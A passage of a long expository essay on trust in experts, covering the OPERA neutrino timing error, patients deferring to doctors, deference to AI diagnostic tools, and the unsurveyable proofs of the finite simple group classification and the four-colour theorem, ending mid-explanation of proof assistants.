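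CERN also built two general-purpose detectors. ATLAS measures a photon's energy from the electric charge the photon releases in liquid argon, and CMS from the flash of light it makes in a crystal. The collaborations calibrate their detectors separately, so a mistake in one should not appear in the other. If each detector's energy scale is uncertain by 0.2 GeV and the errors are independent, averaging the two results reduces the uncertainty to 0.2/√2, or about 0.14 GeV. Averaging does not reduce an error that both detectors share.

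The second detector also helped physicists interpret a discrepancy in the first detector's results. ATLAS found a mass of 126.02 GeV from photon pairs but 124.51 GeV from the four-particle decays. If this gap had reflected something real, such as two different particles, CMS should have seen a gap in the same direction. Instead, its photon result, 124.70 GeV, was lower than its four-particle result, 125.59 GeV. The gaps therefore looked like effects of chance or the instruments, and the combined analysis found the four measurements consistent with a single mass.

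The two experiments do share an accelerator, and both use the known mass of another particle, the Z boson, to set their energy scales. The collaborations also wrote their fitting programs with the same statistical software. They judged the effect of the shared Z mass negligible. That judgment depended on people who knew both experiments, as a similar judgment about an airliner's paired flight computers would.

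### OPERA's neutrinos

In September 2011 OPERA, a collaboration with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos had travelled there from CERN faster than light. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the 730 kilometres. The neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, or 18 metres ahead. The physicists estimated the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, too small for chance to be a good explanation.

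OPERA's physicists blinded their analysis by first using outdated timing corrections, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive a meaningless 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. They put in the new corrections only after the analysis was complete, which removed 987.8 nanoseconds and left 60.7. Blinding kept anyone from steering the result towards or away from the speed of light, but it could not reveal a fault in the clock.

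About 15 members declined to sign the paper because they wanted more checks before publication. Physicists elsewhere were also doubtful. When a star exploded in a nearby galaxy in 1987, its neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light after a journey of about 168,000 years. If the neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the fraction OPERA reported, about one part in 40,000, they would have arrived four years early. The comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's.

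That autumn CERN sent OPERA neutrinos in bursts of about 3 nanoseconds instead of 10,500, which made it much easier to tell when each one had set out. The 20 neutrinos OPERA recorded arrived 62 nanoseconds early on average. The test ruled out one possible source of error, and some of the members who had withheld their signatures now signed. But OPERA had timed the new neutrinos with the same clock, so it had repeated any error in it, much like Wright's identical experts.

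In December, while rechecking the timing system, OPERA members found that an optical fibre was not fully plugged in. The fibre, about 8 kilometres long, carried the time from a satellite receiver on the surface to the clock underground. Less light got through the loose connection, so the receiving circuit responded about 73 nanoseconds late. The underground clock was behind as a result, and it recorded each neutrino as arriving too early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had the opposite effect, of about 15 nanoseconds. Together the two faults accounted for 73 − 15 = 58 nanoseconds, nearly all of the neutrinos' apparent early arrival.

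The physicists used LVD, another detector in the same underground laboratory, to find out how long the connection had been loose. Muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere, occasionally pass through both detectors. The physicists compared the times that the two had recorded for the same muons and found that OPERA's clock had been wrong from 2008 until December 2011, which covered the whole measurement. ICARUS, a third detector at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the short bursts, and the results showed no sign that the neutrinos were faster than light. OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator resigned in March 2012 after a divisive vote of no confidence.

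Nothing suggests that anyone at OPERA was dishonest, so trust in colleagues' character, which Hardwig emphasised in 1991, would not have protected readers from this mistake. The members who declined to sign also complicate his advice to defer. They did not know about the connector, and most could not have redone the timing work, but they could judge that their colleagues had not yet checked enough to support such an extraordinary claim. Once OPERA decided to search the timing system, its specialists could test each link between the satellite receiver and the detector separately, because they knew what each was supposed to do.

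## A patient's consent: deciding for oneself on others' knowledge

The OPERA members who declined to sign were physicists, and they could question the colleagues who had done the timing. A patient choosing a treatment usually has no medical training and may have only a few weeks to decide, yet her doctors normally need her consent. She is supposed to exercise intellectual autonomy, which means governing her own beliefs and decisions, including whom to believe. But she has to rely on other people for most of what she needs to know.

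### What she decides and what she borrows

In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown (2024) uses the example of breast cancer. Many women with an early tumour can have either a mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, or a lumpectomy, which removes less tissue and is followed by radiation to kill any remaining cancer cells. Doctors consider neither treatment clinically superior, so the choice depends on what the woman cares about. One woman may want to keep her breast, while another may live far from a hospital and want to avoid weeks of travelling for radiation.

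The claim that the treatments are equally good rests largely on clinical trials. In the best known, Bernard Fisher and colleagues followed more than 1,800 American and Canadian women for 20 years and found no significant difference in survival. Cancer returned in the same breast in about 14 percent of women after a lumpectomy with radiation, compared with 39 percent after a lumpectomy alone. A patient can use these figures but cannot check them. In 1994 the public learned that Roger Poisson, a surgeon in Montreal, had falsified records of some patients he enrolled in the group's trials. The investigators reanalysed the data without his patients and reached the same conclusion. Women who had chosen a lumpectomy because of the trial could not have detected the fraud, and they had to trust the experts who said it did not change the result.

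| What the decision depends on | Who knows it | What the patient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether keeping the breast is worth the radiation and the chance that cancer returns there | The patient | Decide, perhaps with relatives who know her well |
| Whether the lump is cancer, and of what type | The pathologist who examined the tissue | Ask for a second pathologist's opinion |
| How the treatments compare | The doctors and statisticians who ran the trials | Ask for the figures, and whether the trials included women like her |
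| Whether the anaesthetic is pure and of the right strength | The manufacturer's chemists and government inspectors | Almost nothing |
| Whether the radiation machine delivers the intended dose | The physicists who calibrate it | Almost nothing |

Only the first row is mainly hers to judge, and even there she needs facts from the other rows. Those facts reflect other people's priorities, because researchers decide which outcomes a trial will measure. If they record survival but not lasting arm pain, the results don't help a woman who cares about the pain. Brown adds that doctors may tolerate more or less risk than their patients without either side noticing.

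The decision can be her own even if she does not understand everything in the table. Brown borrows the idea of a "decisionally necessary" belief, one that must be true for the decision to count as autonomous. A man considering a vasectomy has to know that it will make him infertile, but not how the body produces sperm. The breast cancer patient has to know that a lumpectomy usually means radiation too, and that the cancer may come back.

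In one British case, an obstetrician withheld such a fact from her patient, Nadine Montgomery. She did not tell Montgomery that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, because she thought Montgomery would then ask for a caesarean section, which she believed was not in Montgomery's interest. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Montgomery. Even if the doctor knew more about childbirth, she was not entitled to decide which risks Montgomery should take. Doctors in Britain must now take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant, and about reasonable alternatives.

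### How well people know what they don't understand

A patient who signs a consent form may overestimate how well she understands the treatment. Frank Keil's examples of the helicopter and the bicycle, mentioned earlier, illustrate the same tendency. He and Leonid Rozenblit tested it in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be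 because people notice at once when they have forgotten a capital, but seeing a zipper's teeth can make them feel they know how the teeth lock together.

Self-ratings show only what people think they know, so the psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested their knowledge directly in 2006. She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw the missing frame, pedals and chain. She then asked them to choose the correct version of each part from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. The most common mistake was a chain running around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

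| Group | People | At least one mistake in drawing | At least one mistake in choosing pictures | Average self-rating before the test, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 |
| Keen cyclists | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 |

The hint did not help the second group, though Lawson attributed its higher error rate largely to a different mix of men and women. Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all such people in her study had learned to ride. After the test, the non-experts lowered their ratings by an average of only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Their ratings were also only a rough guide to their scores.

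Other researchers have repeated the basic finding. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested it with 48 children in each of three school grades. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 adults to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings for the explained device fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. Two further experiments, with 327 and 264 people, added a comparison group that explained nothing, because people often give lower ratings the second time anyway.

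Meyers and colleagues also found that trying to explain a zipper lowered people's ratings of their knowledge about snow. The usual account of the illusion does not predict this, because it says people lower their ratings when they discover a particular gap. Failing at one explanation seems to make people doubt their knowledge more generally. In earlier work, the same laboratory found that people who had tried and failed to explain something moved their opinions on economic issues further towards a consensus of economists than towards an identical consensus of the public.

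Brown recommends "teach back", in which the doctor asks the patient to explain the plan in her own words. This resembles the explanation step in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, and it can reveal a misunderstanding before she consents. Evidence from Meyers and colleagues suggests that it might also make her more willing to defer, so a doctor should use it to correct misunderstandings, not to win an argument.

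How much the illusion matters depends partly on what a patient means when she says she understands her treatment. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. A patient who says she understands radiation treatment may likewise mean that she knows about the appointments and side effects, which matter more to her decision than how radiation damages a cell. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people supplement their sketchy theories with an ability to judge who knows what. So a patient with only a rough idea of her illness can do well, as long as she notices when she needs help.

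People also confuse other people's knowledge with their own. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented natural phenomena without explaining them. Participants thought they understood a phenomenon better if they had read that scientists understood it. This did not happen when the scientists were said to be keeping their explanation secret, so the feeling seems to depend on believing that one could get the explanation. A patient whose doctors can explain everything may make the same mistake.

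Sloman and Philip Fernbach describe two studies in *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (Nautilus, 2017). In one, people searched the internet for answers to simple finance questions, then played an investment game where those answers didn't help. They bet more on their own performance than people who had not searched, but played no better and earned less. In the other, doctors and nurses on Reddit said that patients who had looked up their symptoms knew little more than other patients but were highly confident. The second study is weaker evidence, because the clinicians were volunteers and may have been annoyed by the patients they described.

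AI models give explanations more readily than search engines. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that they will worsen the illusion, especially when a shallow answer sounds deep. Sloman and Rabb's result makes this plausible, because a chatbot that answers any question gives its user constant access to explanations she has never worked through.

### Whether deferring costs her autonomy

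Some philosophers have described a fully autonomous thinker as someone who never takes another person's word for anything. In their *Introduction* to a book on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed quote Elizabeth Fricker and Linda Zagzebski, who both reject this ideal. Fricker thinks that anyone who tried to live by it would have to be paranoid, mentally deficient or incoherent. Hardwig thought that such a person would end up with worse beliefs. Fricker and Zagzebski disagree about what should replace the ideal.

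Fricker treats an expert's word as evidence like any other. On this view, a patient who believes her doctor because she has reason to think him competent and well-meaning still governs her own beliefs. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly held in 1972 that an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgment, but must have independent reasons to think it likely to be correct and must weigh it against contrary evidence.

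Zagzebski argues for more deference. Once the patient has conscientiously judged that the doctor is more likely than she is to be right about a medical question, she should adopt the doctor's belief, and the fact that the doctor holds it should *replace* her own reasons. Philosophers call this preemption. The main argument for it is based on track records: if the doctor is right more often, the patient is more likely to be wrong than right each time she lets her own reasons override the doctor's view. This holds even when she finds her reasons persuasive, because she found them persuasive the other times too.

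Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption would oblige people to accept even an outrageous claim from an authority, because it removes the beliefs they would need to recognise the claim as outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, so that a patient weighs her doctor's word with everything else she knows. Christoph Jäger adds that when a patient and her doctor reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, the patient has learned that her reasons were good, so it would be odd to discard them.

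Much of this dispute turns on how good the doctor's judgment is, and Brown thinks that patients tend to overestimate it. In studies she cites, between 28 and 40 percent of doctors got at least one of three simple numerical questions wrong, such as converting a percentage into a number out of 1,000. Many also misinterpret screening tests. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and that the test detects 90 percent of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9 percent of healthy women. Among 1,000 women there will be

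10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms and 990 × 0.09 ≈ 89 false ones,

so a woman with a positive result has a 9/98, or roughly 9 percent, chance of having cancer. A doctor who confuses this with the 90 percent detection rate will overstate her risk tenfold.

Brown still concludes that most patients do better by deferring, because a flawed expert usually knows more than they do. In her view, deferring threatens their autonomy when they overestimate what the expert knows, or when they have a more accurate estimate but cannot act on it. A patient can legally refuse an operation, but refusing does not give her access to the treatment she would prefer, and disagreeing with a medical team takes unusual confidence.

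If deference is usually wise, why should anyone work things out for herself? Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, answers that independent judgment makes experts' agreement more reliable. Dellsén rejects another answer, that people must think for themselves in order to understand, because a person can understand something without ever judging whether it is true. A nurse could explain, for example, how stray cancer cells may survive a lumpectomy and why radiation reduces the danger. The patient might then see how the facts fit together and say what skipping the radiation would risk, while taking every fact on trust. Dellsén's reason for thinking independently applies to a doctor who gives a second opinion but not to the patient, since nobody will consult her about cancer.

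The patient has a more practical reason to think about her treatment. Zagzebski's argument applies only where the doctor is the better judge, and the doctor is no better than the patient at judging how much she would mind losing a breast. To choose a treatment that fits that preference, she needs to understand roughly what each one would do to her.

### Choosing between two doctors

Suppose one surgeon tells a patient that her cancer is too widespread for a lumpectomy, while another thinks one would be safe. She cannot defer to both. Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use in such a case.

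The patient may be unable to judge whether a shadow on the scan is cancer, but she can listen to the two surgeons' arguments and notice whether each can answer the other's objections. Goldman thought that doing better in such an exchange could be an indirect sign of expertise. But it may also be a sign of practice in debating, and she will often hear each surgeon separately.

She can also find out what other specialists think. Goldman warned, as Dellsén later did, that agreement is worth less when experts merely repeat one another. If a hospital panel of six doctors recommends a mastectomy, all six may be relying on one radiologist's reading of the scan. People are bad at allowing for this. In experiments published in 2019, Sami Yousif and colleagues found that participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether several sources had reached it independently or had all drawn on one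 original source. This was true even when participants had just said that independent sources were more believable. The patient should therefore ask whether the second surgeon had the scan read again.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of the two surgeons, including the surgeons' qualifications. She can learn from their licences and specialist training that both have met a minimum standard, but probably not which of them is right.

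An expert's interests and biases may be more revealing. A surgeon may earn more from one operation, or may favour the one he performs most often. Brown cites Alexander Guerrero's point that patients have reason to be cautious when an expert's interests differ from theirs, and that they often have little way of finding out whether they do. A second opinion from a surgeon who has nothing to gain from the operation is useful even if she is no more skilled.

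That leaves the surgeons' track records. A layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens when an astronomer predicted, and can use this to judge the astronomer's other claims. Surgical results are harder to use. If a surgeon has had no serious complications in 50 similar operations, the calculation for failure-free flying hours puts the upper limit on his rate of serious complications at about 3/50, or 6 percent. That is too imprecise to separate a good surgeon from an average one. Surgeons who accept difficult cases may also have worse results than less skilled colleagues.

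In this example, the most useful step is probably to have the scan read again by someone who does not know the first result. This tests the fact the surgeons disagree about, and the patient can request it without knowing how to read a scan.

### Can specialists judge one another?

The patient's oncologist has a similar problem, because he depends on laboratories and physicists whose work he cannot assess. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that specialisation has made this a crisis. Each field has its own vocabulary and its own idea of a good argument, so specialists are "logical aliens" to one another. Someone who cannot tell good arguments from bad in a field cannot identify its experts either, and so lacks even the modest autonomy of choosing whom to trust.

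Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, accepts Millgram's picture of the fields but not his conclusion. Some fields have what he calls a litmus test, a kind of success that outsiders can recognise. Nguyen cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning, but he can see that aircraft seldom crash. Trust can then pass from one field to another. Nuclear engineers depend on theoretical physics, so if their reactors work, an outsider has some reason to trust the physicists too. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this indirect calibration. A patient could come to trust the physics behind radiotherapy in the same way, because patients treated with radiation have fewer recurrences.

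Litmus tests also give people grounds to withdraw trust. Nguyen cites the argument that a layperson should distrust nutrition science simply because it reverses its advice so often. But a test of a whole field can miss problems in a particular product. Aeronautical engineering passed Nguyen's test comfortably in 2017, so applying it would not have revealed the problems with the 737 MAX.

Nguyen takes another of Millgram's problems more seriously. Most practical arguments fail under certain conditions, which philosophers call defeaters, and someone who borrows a result from another field may not know them. Nguyen's example is a shoulder exercise that helps people who are stiff from hunching over a laptop. A grateful patient teaches it to a friend, unaware that it does not help stiffness from a car accident and can worsen one rare nerve condition. Finding a trustworthy physiotherapist does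 not solve this, because the physiotherapist isn't there when the patient passes on the exercise.

Millgram hopes that philosophers could translate between fields. Nguyen fears that partial understanding would make outsiders overconfident, as the experiments on explanation suggest it might, and often prefers to close fields off from one another. For example, suppose researchers invent a better blood test for dopamine. They could publish the method and let every hospital try it, or they could run one laboratory that accepts samples collected in a specified way and returns a single number with a list of possible errors. In the second arrangement, users have to watch for mistakes only when taking the sample and reading the result.

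Nguyen concludes that intellectual autonomy comes in different forms that compete with one another. A patient who studies the evidence for her treatment has direct autonomy. One who chooses an oncologist for good reasons and lets him reason in his own way has delegational autonomy. Someone who concentrates on how the specialties fit together, without examining how each one works inside, has management autonomy. Nobody has time to pursue all three fully, and examining the specialties to gain more direct autonomy can make the whole harder to manage.

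Nguyen's laboratory works through an interface that has the same weakness as those between aircraft parts. In breast cancer, a test for hormone receptors helps doctors judge whether hormone-blocking drugs are likely to work. If staff wait too long to preserve the tissue, the test can give a false negative. An oncologist does not need to know the chemistry, but someone has to write the time limit into the instructions, and someone has to record whether the operating theatre met it. Closing off a field therefore works only if people who understand it have foreseen what could go wrong outside their own laboratory. Nguyen agrees that his solution reduces the number of defeaters but is not guaranteed to stop them all.

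### When the adviser is an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange applies the dispute between Zagzebski and her critics to AI. He thinks an AI system can count as an authority in a field where it is demonstrably better than its users. But he thinks users should add its output to their other evidence, where it may carry great weight, rather than let it replace their own reasons.

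He turns this into a rule. The user should normally defer to such a system, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

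Lange argues that the rule keeps experts thinking, so they are less likely to lose their skills, and that it gives them a reason, independent of ethics or law, to supervise the system. He admits that few current AI systems meet his standard for an authority, but he thinks tools that read one kind of medical image come close when they have had rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question unusual results.

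The difficult case for Lange is an AI that is clearly more accurate than the person using it. Suppose an AI reads a certain kind of scan correctly 95 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent, whether or not the patient has cancer. If the doctor always follows the AI, she will be right 95 percent of the time. If she follows her own judgment in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 87.5 percent of the time. Lange acknowledges the force of this track-record argument.

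But weighing two opinions does not mean alternating between them. Suppose also that cancer and no cancer were equally likely beforehand, and that the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently. The AI reports cancer and the doctor sees none. The AI's report favours cancer by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the doctor's reading counts against it by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The combined odds of cancer are

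19/1 × 1/4 = 19/4,

or about 83 percent. A doctor who weighs both readings should still side with the AI, and will do so in every such disagreement. She loses no accuracy by weighing them, but she should be 83 percent confident rather than 95, which might be a good reason to take a tissue sample before operating.

Now suppose the doctor also knows that the patient once had surgery at the spot the AI marked, and that the AI received only the image. If her reading and this history together are 50 times as likely without cancer as with it, the odds become 19 to 50, and the chance of cancer falls to about 28 percent. She should then overrule the AI, even though it is usually more accurate than she is. A doctor who let the AI's report replace her own reasons would have ignored the surgery that justifies overruling it. To see this, she doesn't need to understand the AI's internal calculations.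 She only needs to know what information it received.

A defender of preemption could accept this example and still doubt that doctors would follow the rule well. A doctor who disagrees with an AI can usually think of some reason it might have missed, and the experiments on explanation suggest that she will overrate how well she understands that reason. If so, she will overrule the AI too often. Hospitals could guard against this by asking her to record the specific fact the AI lacked, and later checking whether overruling it had improved diagnoses. Lange's account would then also depend on a track record, that of doctors' decisions to overrule.

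His rule also does not fully fit his general view. On that view, even a weaker reader's opinion should count for something, as the fall from 95 to 83 percent illustrates. But under the rule, a doctor who is only 80 percent accurate is not "comparably reliable", so she defers unless she has new information. In practice this is close to preemption with exceptions. The main difference is how confident she should be after deferring, which the rule does not settle.

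The argument about skills is separate. Sloman and Fernbach describe how Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 and the copilot tried to raise the nose, although one of the first things student pilots learn is to lower it in a stall. All 228 people aboard died. A later report commissioned by the FAA concluded that pilots had come to rely too much on automation. Doctors who only confirm an AI's readings could lose their skills in a similar way. But they could avoid this by reading some scans before seeing the AI's answer, and that practice would help them even if their own reading did not affect the diagnosis. The danger of losing skills is therefore a good reason to keep practising, but it gives little support to Lange's view about how to weigh evidence.

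The patient herself may ask a general-purpose chatbot which operation to have. Under Lange's first condition, she has reason not to defer to it unless someone has validated it for that kind of advice. Even a validated system would have no information about how much she minds losing a breast, or travelling for radiation, unless she provided it. Without that information, it might recommend the wrong operation for her even if it predicted the medical results of both better than her surgeon could.

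## Long proofs before AI: results no one mathematician had checked

A mathematician who reads a proof should not have to take the result on trust, as a patient does with most medical facts, because the proof sets out all the reasons and a trained reader can check them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whom Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, holds that an expert should become convinced by considering the steps alone. In practice, no mathematician could do this for three well-known proofs of the late twentieth century. The classification of finite simple groups was too long for anyone to read in full, and the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture relied on computer calculations that nobody could repeat by hand.

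### Ten thousand pages on symmetry

The movements that leave an object looking the same form what mathematicians call a group. A plain cube has 24 such rotations, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing one of the 24. Some groups break down into smaller ones. For example, the six rotations of a regular hexagon are combinations of half-turns and third-turns. The five rotations of a regular pentagon don't break down, because five is prime. Groups that don't break down are called simple, and they make up all other finite groups in roughly the way that primes make up whole numbers.

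According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The pentagon's group belongs to one of these families, the cyclic groups. Each group in the second family, the alternating groups, contains half the ways of rearranging five or more objects, so the smallest has 120/2 = 60 members. The third family, the groups of Lie type, mostly come from tables of numbers called matrices. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members.

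The hard part is proving that there are no others. Mathematicians had to start with an unknown simple group, assume almost nothing about it, and prove that it was on the list. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes a strategy with four main cases, depending on whether the group is of odd or even type and whether it is small or large. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove an early step, that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of members. Any such group therefore contains a movement that undoes itself when repeated, which gave later mathematicians a place to begin.

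More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Daniel Gorenstein, who drew up a 16-step plan in the early 1970s, was the closest they had to a manager. Estimates of the proof's length range from 5,000 to 15,000 pages, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take the vagueness of Gorenstein's estimates as a sign that even he did not grasp the whole proof. Specialists often could not follow one another's papers. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper for a reference journal, admitted that he had "neither read nor followed all of the details". The historian Alma Steingart concludes that in such cases group theorists relied on the author's reputation.

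Many of the papers contained mistakes. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, considers it impossible to write a very long argument without error, and asks whether such an argument is really a proof. If each page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that 10,000 pages had none would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Group theorists therefore relied on a weaker standard, that specialists could fix any mistake they found without changing the list.

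Gorenstein argued that so many people had worked on simple groups from different perspectives that anything leading to an unknown group would have come up repeatedly. As with agreement among doctors or physicists, the strength of this argument depends on how independently they worked, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe a close circle that shared methods and unpublished papers. Thompson doubted that he could find an overlooked group. When a colleague asked him to imagine that one was missing and that he could not enter heaven until he found it, he said he would have no chance.

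### The quasithin gap

Gorenstein announced that the proof had been finished in February 1981, but the quasithin case was incomplete. Quasithin groups are the small groups of even type. Roughly speaking, a group is quasithin if certain parts of it never contain more than two independent movements that share the same odd prime order and can be done in any sequence with the same result. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on these groups but never published them, and Gorenstein had been misinformed about the state of the work.

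Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on the repair, according to Plus, a mathematics magazine. They published it in 2004 in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. The repair added no new group to the list, and Aschbacher wrote that "(for the moment)" the classification could be regarded as a theorem. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later had to repair another omitted case, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *FormaTheoria*.

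For more than twenty years, mathematicians who cited the classification were in the position Hardwig warned about, because nobody had finished the proof for quasithin groups. They had good reason to trust the experts, and nothing alerted them to the gap, because a theorem with a missing proof causes no trouble if it is true. A missing part in an aircraft, by contrast, may cause a fault that engineers can trace.

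### A second proof before the experts retire

In 1982 Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began writing a shorter proof that would be mostly in one place. They could simplify the argument because they knew the final list of groups, whereas the original researchers were still discovering new ones. They also wanted to supply missing background. Aschbacher says, in an extract reprinted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that the proofs of some "well-known" results used in the original were scattered through the literature or had never appeared in it.

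A 2015 article in Scientific American suggested that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon, then aged between 66 and 71, might be the only people alive who understood the proof. Plus magazine has said that no one completely understands it. Both claims can be true if the four understood the strategy and could find what they needed in the papers, but had not worked through every page. Solomon doubted that anyone had read the whole proof.

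*Last Person Standing*, a 2009 blog post, reports one mathematician's estimate that in twenty years Inna Capdeboscq would be the only unretired person able to repair a newly found gap in the proof. Steingart compares the possible loss of this expertise to the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. Unlike Fogbank's makers, the group theorists knew what they risked losing and began writing it down while they could still ask one another questions.

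It has taken longer than they hoped. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. In 2018 Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023, but in a 2020 email quoted in *Quantitative characterization of finite simple groups* (2023), he moved the date to 2025. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023. He had said that finishing depended most on a case just beyond the quasithin one, and he and Lyons published a paper on that case in 2025.

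Other mathematicians are working on the groups of even type using an almost completely different method. In a 2018 afterword to his history of the classification, Solomon calls this a "belt-and-suspenders approach". Two different arguments are unlikely to fail in the same place, as with the two detectors at CERN. He adds that the Feit–Thompson theorem has no such alternative.

### The four-colour theorem

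The classification was too much for any one reader, even though people had written nearly all of it by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Philosophers paid more attention to this proof than to the classification because a computer had done part of it.

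People could follow the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest. If it had a country with only three neighbours, one could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, then restore the country in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest five-colour map cannot contain such a country. An arrangement that can be ruled out in this way is called reducible. The proof needed a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one.

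Euler's formula shows where to look. Let a map have *C* countries, counting the area outside as one, *B* borders and *V* corners, with three countries meeting at each corner. Then *V* − *B* + *C* = 2. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3*V* = 2*B*. Combining the two equations gives

6*C* − 2*B* = 12.

Each border belongs to two countries, so adding up the number of neighbours each country has gives 2*B*. If every country had six or more neighbours, 2*B* would be at least 6*C* and the left side could not be positive. Therefore at least one country has five or fewer neighbours.

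In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that all these countries are reducible, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements. A computer took more than 1,000 hours to check that they were all reducible.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, so that a mathematician could look over all of it and come to know the conclusion that way. Nobody had surveyed the computer's work. Mathematicians believed its result because their experience with computers led them to believe that the machine and its program had worked properly. The theorem was therefore known partly on empirical grounds, like a result in physics.

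Tymoczko imagined Martians who have a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many theorems that the others can follow, then begins to announce results with only his word that he has checked the proofs, which are too long to write out. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was logically similar, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

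Part of the reply is that mathematicians had much more to rely on than the computer's output. They could explain why the list was sufficient and what the program tested for, and other people could write their own programs to repeat the test. The Martians cannot do any of this with Simon. In 1980, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker also objected that a person who does a long calculation by hand relies on his own accuracy, which is an empirical matter too. If Tymoczko was right, much of mathematics had been partly empirical long before computers.

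These replies refute the comparison with Simon, but Tymoczko's narrower claim still holds, because someone who understands the program still needs evidence that the computer ran it correctly. The computer's reliability turned out to be a minor worry. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant mistake in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the proof and gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had fully verified even the hand-checked part. They wrote a new proof with 633 arrangements, again using a computer.

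### Oranges, and referees who ran out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 percent, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite but enormous calculation. His proof had hundreds of pages of argument and, according to Prospect's *The future of proof*, a three-gigabyte computer file.

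The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They could follow the strategy and check many of the pieces, but only Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson, who had proved part of it, knew the whole proof in detail. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started the Flyspeck project to have a computer check every step, including those written by people.

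### How a proof assistant works

Lean is one of several programs of this kind, which are called proof assistants. A small part of each, the kernel, does the checking. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines a number as even if it equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*. A simplified proof then has four steps:

1. *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, by the definition of "even".
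2. *a* + *b* = 2*j* + 2*k*, by substitution.
3. 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*), by a law of arithmetic already proved in the program's library.
4. *j* + *k* is a whole number, so *a* + *b* is even, by the definition again.

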